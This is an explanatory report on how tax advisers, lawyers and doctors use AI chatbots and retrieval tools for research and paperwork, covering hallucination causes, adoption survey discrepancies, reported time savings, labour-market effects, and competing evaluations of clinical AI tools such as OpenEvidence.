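# How doctors, lawyers, tax advisers and small businesses use AI for search and paperwork, and who gains or loses

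## What do chatbots change in professional work, and how can someone gain or lose?

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and small business owners spend much of their working time looking up rules, going through files, keeping records and answering letters. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of this work. For example, a tax adviser whose client has sold a flat she once lived in might ask a chatbot which tax relief applies, upload the client's file for a summary, and then have the chatbot draft the covering letter. The work may take an hour instead of an afternoon. Whether anyone is better off depends on whether the answers were right, how long the adviser spent checking them, and how the time saved is used.

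Tax advisers commonly use AI for search and paperwork. *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026), from the professional accountancy body ACCA, lists current uses including collating a client's pension and cryptocurrency records for a return, setting out an inheritance tax position in a report, and reviewing legislation and case law. (PCRT is the code of conduct for tax work shared by seven UK bodies.) *The ethics of AI* (2026), in the trade magazine Tax Adviser, groups the uses into research, document review, note-taking and the automation of routine steps such as reminders and checks on new clients. Much of this is back-office work that clients do not see, such as bookkeeping, scheduling, filing, billing and routine correspondence.

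### The tools

The adviser's chatbot is a program for talking to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train the LLM to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions and write, summarise or edit documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known chatbots.

An LLM working alone does not look anything up. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and that their output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. A retrieval-based tool first fetches documents from a chosen collection, such as a publisher's tax library, and then has the LLM answer from them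 with citations. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people now use that name for any system that inserts search results into the model's instructions, usually without showing them to the user. General chatbots can search the web similarly, so the practical difference is often the quality of the collection.

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, these products usually capture the conversation, transcribe it, and summarise the transcript, often using a template. They may also add clinical codes, draft a referral letter or suggest a follow-up appointment. Some products take their summaries directly from the transcript, while others compose new text from it, which carries a greater risk of including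 something nobody said. NHS England tells clinics to ensure that users review and approve the output before anything else is done with it.

Software does not always require human review, however. ACCA describes programs that prepare and submit tax returns automatically, and in which a firm can make review optional.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an LLM presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations to two stages of LLM development.

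During initial training, an LLM learns to continue text plausibly. It learns spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a stranger's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can only produce a likely-looking date. Kalai and colleagues analyze such errors by using the probability an LLM assigns to each statement to classify the statement as valid or invalid. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying statements. They also show, in a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear often. The argument assumes that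 the training text has no errors, but real training text does.

Many professional questions concern facts that few documents record. The basic rate of income tax appears in countless documents, but the reasoning of a minor tribunal decision may appear in only one. *PhantomBench* (2026) raises this concern for healthcare and law, where specialised terms are common and users often turn to a model because they lack the expertise to judge its reply.

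Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests of models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose among models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess. If tests deducted a point for each error, guessing would raise the average score only when the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

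Retrieval helps because the answer depends less on what the model absorbed in training, but it doesn't eliminate errors. The error analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also covers models that search and retrieve. A search can fetch a rule that Parliament has since repealed, and an LLM can misstate a correct document.

*AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) describes three cases before the UK's First-tier Tax Tribunal that illustrate the forms that errors take. In *Harber* (2023) a taxpayer relied on nine decisions that did not exist. In *Zzaman* (2025) the decisions were real but mostly irrelevant, and the most relevant of them went against the taxpayer's argument. In *Elden* (2026) a firm of chartered accountants had prepared a written argument with summaries of five cases. The tribunal read the cases, concluded that AI had produced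 the summaries, and found that nobody had checked them carefully enough. Summarising a document can look safer than asking an open question because the source is at hand, but somebody still has to check the summary against it.

Any estimate of time saved therefore has to subtract the time spent checking. ACCA advises members to treat AI output as the work of a junior colleague. An adviser who already knows the tax relief on the client's flat can confirm the answer in a minute, but one who doesn't will have to do most of the research anyway. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary similarly tells judges that AI tools may help them find material they would recognise as correct, but are a poor way to find new information they cannot verify.

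### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. A tax adviser's job includes summarising files, but also interviewing clients, judging how much risk they will accept, and taking responsibility for the return. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that a technology may complete many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Sometimes this is because the law requires a person. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report published by OpenAI, gives the example of court reporters. AI could do most of their tasks, but in most US jurisdictions a human must still certify each transcript. In other occupations, clients want a person they trust, or the work requires physical labour.

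Automating one task in a job can change how many people an employer needs, even if the job survives. Economists usually separate three effects, and *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) is a standard reference for them.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for someone's work because a tool now does it. Dismissals are its visible form, but a firm can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing a bookkeeper who retires or by taking on one trainee where it used to take two.

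The demand effect works in the other direction, through cost. Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year at five hours each, and a tool cuts the time to four. The same number of returns then takes 4,000 hours of labour instead of 5,000, so the firm needs 250 more returns to keep everyone as busy as before. Whether it can find them depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If labour is the only cost, the firm passes the whole saving on to clients, and the elasticity is a constant ε, then total hours are proportional to h^(1−ε), where h is the hours per return. Cutting h raises total hours when ε is greater than one and lowers them when ε is less than one. Few people will buy more tax returns because the price has fallen, though some may pay for advice they used to go without. A firm that keeps its fees the same gives clients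 no such reason to buy more, but it may still expand if people are already waiting, as they are at many medical practices.

The last effect is the creation of new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Somebody has to check the output, decide which client data staff may enter, and fit the tool into the firm's other software. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a study of Danish workplaces, groups such tasks under content generation, oversight of AI output and integration of the tools. The new tasks may well go to different people than the old ones did. For example, if a chatbot writes the drafts that a trainee used to write, the trainee loses that work and a partner takes on the new task of checking them.

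Theory does not settle which effect is largest. The largest effect can differ between two services in the same firm. It can also differ between the short run, when fees and staffing are fixed, and a period of several years.

### Who can gain and who can lose

An hour saved in a tax practice or a clinic can benefit several parties. The professional may go home earlier, see another client or earn more. Support staff, such as secretaries, paralegals and bookkeepers, may spend less time on dull tasks, or the firm may need fewer of them. The firm's owner, who in a one-person practice is also the professional, gains when the same work costs less to produce. Clients can receive a faster, better or cheaper service. In medicine, an insurer or the state often pays the bill instead of the patient, and a visit that leaves doctor and patient more content could still cost that payer more. The software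 vendor earns its subscription fee even if the tool saves no time.

Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay or clients as lower prices. It depends partly on how the firm charges, since an hour saved reduces the client's bill under hourly billing but benefits the firm under a fixed fee. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, whether a more productive worker earns more depends on whether the worker or the employer drove the adoption, how wages are set in that occupation, and whether the tool draws users away from more valuable tasks. Some workers may take the benefit as a more pleasant job at the same salary.

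Losses can fall on people who did not choose the tool. If a chatbot is wrong about a tax relief, the client may face the tax bill and a penalty, although the adviser remains answerable for the advice. Clients can also lose confidentiality, and ACCA regards entering their data into a public AI tool without consent as a likely breach. How much a worker loses when their tasks disappear depends on what other work they can get. In economic scenarios from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, some office workers have to find jobs in other occupations, and unemployment can rise while they look.

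### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are the natural way to measure adoption, meaning whether a person or firm actually uses a tool, as long as the people who reply resemble those who do not. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. In each of two rounds, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, at randomly chosen workplaces, and 25,000 responded in the late 2024 round. A vendor that polls its own customers starts from a much narrower group. Even a careful survey records only the time people believe they saved, and few of them have timed the same work without the tool.

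A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the tool, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and any difference in speed or accuracy larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the tool. Such trials give the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but each covers one tool and one set of tasks, usually for a few weeks or months. Models change so quickly that a trial from 2024 may describe software nobody would now choose. A short trial also ends before employers have reconsidered pay or clients have asked for lower fees.

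Difference-in-differences studies follow real workplaces for longer. They compare the change over time in a group affected by something with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if average pay rises from 100 to 106 among chatbot users and from 100 to 104 among comparable non-users, the estimated effect is 2. This is accurate only if pay in both groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. If ambitious workers adopt chatbots first and would have won larger raises anyway, the estimate wrongly counts that difference as an effect of the chatbots. The method also misses effects that both groups share. If AI pushed down fees across a whole profession, users and non-users would both earn less, and the comparison could show no effect.

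An exposure study estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, usually from lists of tasks. Richmond covers more than 900 US occupations but considers exposure alone too blunt to predict which jobs will face disruption soon. The report therefore adds estimates of how much each job needs a human and how much demand would change if the price fell by 10%. OpenAI's own model GPT-5.4 produced both sets of estimates, and Richmond describes the demand figures as rough indicators.

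Exposure is easy to confuse with adoption. Two law firms with the same mix of tasks are equally exposed, even if one uses AI daily and the other has banned it. When employment falls in exposed occupations, the cause may be AI or something else that affected them, such as higher interest rates. Humlum and Vestergaard linked answers from their survey to monthly records of pay and hours so they could compare employers that had adopted chatbots with employers in the same occupations that had not.

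## How much do people use AI at work, and why do surveys disagree?

Estimates of how widely Americans used AI at work in late 2025 run from 18% to 78%. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a staff note from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compares the surveys behind these estimates. About 18% of firms used AI, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it in some form. About 41% of workers used generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs.

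| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage describes | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | Firms, each counting once | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (academic economists) | 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter | Workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | 1,032 business executives | Firms, each counting in proportion to its employees | 78% |

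### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose a town has ten accountancy firms and 100 accountants. Nine of the firms have two accountants each and do not use AI. The tenth has bought an AI tool, and half of its 82 accountants use it. Then 10% of the firms use AI, 41% of the accountants use it, and 82% work at a firm that has adopted it.

The US economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the Census Bureau's survey up to early October 2026 and found that about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in the size groups below 50.

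Firm size seems to explain only a minority of the gap between the two business surveys, although Allen considers differences in the samples and in the unit counted the main source of the spread. Applying Willison's rates to the national distribution of firm sizes implies that about 23% of firms use AI and that these firms employ about 34% of workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a news summary of a Census supplement, gives similar figures of 18% and 32%. Weighting by employment thus adds 11 to 14 percentage points, but the two surveys are 60 points apart. The executives' survey finds 69% even when each firm in its sample counts equally. That sample contains more large firms than the Census one, but Willison's rates would still give only about 30% for it. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the questions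 and in who answers them.

### What counts as using AI

The Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives about seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A parcel company with sorting robots can therefore count as an adopter even if nobody there has used a chatbot. Counting only firms that generate text with LLMs lowers the survey's adoption figure from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks, which leaves out firms that used it only before then. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job, with no such time limit.

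A change in the Census Bureau's question shows how much wording can matter. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", so a law firm that used a chatbot only for billing letters could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions". Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services, to about 33% of firms, and by 159% in manufacturing. Under the old question, the rate for all firms had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year.

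In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again. To comply with an executive order from President Trump, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and reminds them of the old name. The share answering yes has barely changed. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, shows 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports a rise in "do not know" answers, so the new wording may make growth look slightly smaller than it is.

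Even when the question is clear, the person filling in the form may not know the answer. A partner may be unaware that the trainees use chatbots. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the spread in survey results, because executives now report so much use. Executives are well placed to know what their firm has bought, but they may feel pressure to present it as efficient and up to date. Employees give a lower figure. In August 2026, 49% of US employees in Gallup's regularly updated poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, said their organisation had integrated AI, though some of the others may not have known whether it had.

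### How often workers use AI

In the same August 2026 poll, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures a year earlier as 45%, 23% and 10%. The Real-Time Population Survey shows similar growth. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 41% in the last quarter of 2025 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

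Surveys of workers agree more closely when they measure AI use over the same period. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a household survey from March 2026, in which 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 listed job tasks. But 30% of those users had not used it in the past week, so about 39% of all workers had used it that week. The Real-Time Population Survey also found 39% for weekly use, in the second quarter of 2026. About 13% of workers in the Census survey had used AI every day that week, close to Gallup's 16%. A figure above 50% therefore includes many people who use AI only occasionally.

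Search and paperwork are the most common uses of AI at work. In the Census survey, 37% of workers had used AI to look for information or technical help, 32% to write communications or documents, 31% to interpret, translate or summarise information, and 27% for administrative tasks. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

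Professional firms use AI more than most others, but general surveys measure their use only roughly. Gallup found that 29% of employees in finance and 24% in professional services used AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in every other industry except technology. Professional services include lawyers and accountants, but also advertising agencies and computer firms, and Allen notes that the published data do not separate them. The Census category for health care also includes child care. Surveys of single professions, which later sections use, give more detail but usually have smaller or less representative samples.

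American figures do not apply to other countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about 25%. The Real-Time Population Survey put the US share at 33% in the third quarter of that year. Part of the gap may come from method, since the US survey is online and people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with computers. Henseke also cites research that attributes most of the gap to differences in the workforce, the mix of firms, and how much employers encourage AI use.

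### How many hours AI takes up and saves

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who works with one all day both count as weekly users, so the Real-Time Population Survey also measures hours. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, or from 98 to 151 minutes in a 40-hour week. The share of hours saved, published as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rose from 1.41% to 2.17%, or from about 34 to 52 minutes. The share of hours saved hardly grew between the first and second quarters of 2026, although more workers had started to use the tools.

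These are averages over all workers, and non-users count as saving nothing. If users and non-users work similar hours, the average person who used generative AI in a given week in mid-2026 spent about six and a half hours with it and saved a little over two hours. That is about 20 minutes saved per hour of use.

The savings are also very unequal. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in summer 2026. A third of them used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Half of all hours saved went to 8% of workers. The proportion saving at least an hour a week was 50% in professional services and 26% in health care and social assistance. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but they used an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

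One reason the average stays low is that most people use AI for only a few of their tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in less than 3% of tasks do at least half of the people doing them use it. Epoch AI, a research group, asked 1,106 employed adults about ten work tasks. Of those who maintain records, a typical back-office task, 25% used AI to do it. Where AI did part of a task, workers reported saving time in only 37% of cases.

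Such light use makes it hard for studies to detect any effect on employment. If AI saves 2% of working hours, employment would fall by only about 2% even if every saved hour became a job cut, and ordinary fluctuations can hide a change of that size. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) re-analysed two comparisons of US occupations that had found no clear decline in employment. Neither comparison could rule out that all the reported time savings had turned into lower employment.

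### Why reported savings may be too high

The Real-Time Population Survey asks people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, so they have to estimate. They may remember that a chatbot drafted a letter in seconds but forget the 15 minutes they spent correcting it, and they may never hear of an error that a colleague fixed later. Both mistakes inflate the reported savings. People may also understate the savings, for example by forgetting about AI features inside software they use every day, but overstatement seems more likely overall.

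Estimates of time saved are also uncertain because respondents choose a bracket, and the highest is "more than four hours". In the Census household survey, which asks a similar question, 15% of those who had used AI in the past week chose that bracket. They add 45 minutes to the average user's saving if they saved five hours each, and 90 minutes if they saved ten. Only 3% said they had lost time by using AI.

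The time an employee saves may also not show up in the firm's results. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had implemented AI told Gallup it had improved their productivity and efficiency. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the executives answered earlier and some of their firms did not use AI. But an employee can truthfully say that AI saved an hour on a report even if the firm produces nothing more.

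Vendors publish much larger figures than these. According to OpenAI data from December 2025, reported in Fortune (2026), workers who use AI at companies with ChatGPT enterprise accounts save nearly an hour a day. That is about what the average American worker saves in a week, and roughly twice the daily saving that the Real-Time Population Survey implies for weekly users. The figure may be accurate for OpenAI's customers, but those companies bought the product because they expected it to help, and employees who found it useless have probably stopped using it. A vendor can also choose which results to publish. A small tax practice that subscribes should not expect the same saving.

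Surveys can disagree because they ask different people. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 51% of workers who use AI at least monthly say it is making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. The share for all workers is about 28%, so a vendor that asked only users would get a figure almost twice as high, even if everyone answered honestly.

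## What do doctors look up with AI, and how reliable are the answers?

US doctors use AI more for summarising medical research than for any other task. In the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% said they used it for summaries of research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. The AMA surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered the question about tasks.

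| Task for which doctors use AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

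In the AMA survey, 72% of doctors had brought at least one of 17 listed uses of AI into their practice, and another 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The headline figure of 81% combines the two groups, so it counts awareness as well as use. The AMA's own summary and The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* both treat it as the share of doctors who use AI, while EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* separates the groups and gives 72% for known use. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so its figure of 38% covers use alone, and the comparable rise is from 38% to 72%.

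Doximity, an online network for US doctors that offers its own AI tools, also found that search was the most common use of AI. It surveyed 3,151 doctors in two rounds. In the second, between November 2025 and January 2026, 35% used AI for literature search and 29% for voice-based notes, up from 22% and 20% in spring 2025. Doximity warns that its respondents may not represent all doctors, but its figure for search is close to the AMA's. Across both rounds, 37% of doctors used AI at least daily, compared with 16% of all US employees in Gallup's August 2026 poll.

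### British GPs and the tools they find for themselves

British general practitioners (GPs) have used AI much less, and mainly for paperwork. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 report written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in their clinical work. Of these users, 57% used it to write notes, 44% for administrative tasks, and 28% (about 8% of all the GPs surveyed) to support clinical decisions. Some of the 45% of users who used AI for professional development were probably also looking up medical facts.

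In an online survey of 1,005 GPs in January 2025, a similar share, 25%, used generative AI. About a quarter of those users had asked it for possible diagnoses, and a similar share for treatment options. Both British surveys are older than the AMA's latest, which explains part of the gap between British and American use, though the American figure had already reached 48% in 2024.

In the Nuffield Trust survey, just over half of the GPs who used AI had obtained a tool themselves. Of all GPs surveyed, 11% used only such tools and another 4% combined them with tools from their practice. GPs under 35 used tools they had obtained themselves almost twice as often as those aged 55 or over. Some local health authorities forbade all AI use, while others encouraged trials.

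Doctors' training in AI has not kept up with their use of it. In the January 2025 survey, 95% of GPs said they had received no professional training in using generative AI at work, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it, although only 3% reported a ban. American doctors have had somewhat more help, but 27% of those in the AMA survey had no AI training from any source.

GPs in more deprived areas are also less likely to use AI. The Nuffield Trust found that 27% of them did, compared with 35% in more affluent areas. The gap was greatest for tools supplied by the practice, so a GP in a poorer area is less likely to have a tool that somebody else has chosen, paid for and perhaps checked. If AI improves care or saves time, these practices and their patients will be slower to benefit.

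### How OpenEvidence answers a question

In the US, the best-known tool that doctors obtain for themselves is OpenEvidence, a medical search service run by a company of the same name. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), doctors sign up with their federal ID number for licensed providers and pay nothing for the core product. STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals* notes that the company avoided the usual hospital purchasing process by going directly to doctors. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that the company now also offers to connect its service to hospitals' electronic records for free.

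Suppose a family doctor asks OpenEvidence which blood tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. The tool searches its collection of medical literature for relevant guidelines and studies, and an LLM uses them to write an answer with citations that the doctor can open. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* describes a collection of 35 million publications and a check that rejects answers without proper sources. An ordinary search takes seconds, while a slower mode for harder questions compares hundreds of studies and uses about 100 times as much computing.

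OpenEvidence's collection includes material that a general web search may not reach. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* describes an agreement that lets OpenEvidence draw on the full text of JAMA, a leading medical journal, and its sister journals. Full text helps because abstracts often leave out details such as which patients a trial excluded.

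Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, reports that OpenEvidence gives no answer when the research is inconclusive. Kalai and colleagues want tests of LLMs to encourage this kind of restraint. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that grades the quality of the evidence behind each answer (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*).

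Invented references seem to be rare. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked OpenEvidence 150 standard questions and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the claims. The LLM can still misread a real paper or cite an irrelevant one, and most of the real decisions cited to the tax tribunal in *Zzaman* were irrelevant.

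### Who asks, and about what

OpenEvidence told NBC News in May 2026 that about 650,000 US doctors, or 65%, actively used its service, and that they had used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* reproduces that part of NBC's report.

A study published in JAMA in October 2026 by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues gives lower numbers. As Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises it, 952,008 US clinicians sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The number who used it in a given month rose from 355 to 703,265, but this includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Only 556,200 physicians appear in the study at all, fewer than the company had counted as active users. The researchers may have left out some users whose details they could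 not verify, but the company's figure looks too high. The same is true of its estimate that 40% of US doctors use the service daily, since in the AMA survey only 39% used any AI tool to summarise research, however often. (Some OpenEvidence users may have ticked a different task.)

Adoption has been very fast even by the lower numbers. The JAMA study is the best evidence on what clinicians ask. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of questions concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up about a third of all questions, and diagnosis only 13.9%. According to Nonalgorithmic, the share of questions about fields other than the clinician's own ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine.

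Emergency doctors see every kind of illness, so they naturally ask about other fields. But doctors are less able to notice a wrong answer outside their own field, and in an emergency they may have only minutes to decide. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, points out that most published tests of medical AI cover diagnosis and exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how well it answers the treatment questions that doctors mostly ask. It also notes that three of the study's authors worked for the company and that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. The study did not check whether the answers were right.

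### How often AI advice could cause harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers. The researchers, most of them at Stanford and Harvard, updated the study in mid-2026 with newer models. They used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with details changed to protect the patients. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

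The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four retrieval-based clinical tools. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing for the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the weakest system.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test, and the rest were harmful recommendations. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. The graders preferred GPT-5.5's advice, which was cancelling the dose and referring the patient to an allergy specialist. A doctor may catch a harmful recommendation by questioning it,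 but an omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true and every citation real.

These rates probably overstate how often doctors would be misled. An LLM graded the answers and counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. Each case had also puzzled a primary care doctor, so the error rate for a simple question about a dose may be much lower. But every system did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, and real patients' records are full of such details.

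The second part of the study was a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but lower than many AI systems working alone. The physicians who used the chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted all its recommendations, they would have outscored it, because they also thought of things it had missed.

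OpenEvidence (2026) used this trial to claim in a press release that doctors chose its service over all other external AI chatbots combined. When free to use anything, doctors consulted OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their 202 responses (about 45) and the other chatbots for 19.8% (about 40). A lead of about five responses is weak evidence about doctors in general, especially since the researchers recruited participants through social media and mailing lists at academic hospitals.

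Competing vendors advertised other results. In a post by Mullie (2026), *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Doximity announced that its tool had beaten OpenEvidence. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place for AMBOSS. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe error rates among the four clinical tools.

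### Are specialised tools better than general chatbots?

Two other tests from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes the first, which Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published in Nature Medicine. They compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests, where a panel of three AI models judged the answers. They also did better on 100 questions from physicians, where three doctors rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

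OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected that general models may have been trained on the answers to the standard tests, a weakness the journal's reviewers had also raised. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests according to the rules.

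*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence during one week, again without knowing which system had written each one. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored about 25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on source quality, usefulness, completeness and ease of checking.

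This result calls for caution. OpenEvidence itself emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and only 1.8% responded. The typical comparison took about two minutes, which is enough to judge whether an answer looks right but hardly enough to look up the evidence. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter. The test also gives no error rate, because it measures which answer physicians preferred, and both answers could be wrong or both good enough.

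The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU researchers took their physicians' questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and in each test the kind of tool that had supplied the questions did best. Doctors may send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre and also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as drug doses but takes tricky cases to a general model. The source of the questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, though, because OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, when Feng and colleagues used questions from one of the standard tests.

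The study by Wu and colleagues is the most informative of the three because it used cases from neither product and measured potential harm instead of preference. It favours the specialised tools, but that ranking may not last. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence released three new models in September, and the general models also have newer versions. None of these tests followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence to claim that any such system improves patients' health.

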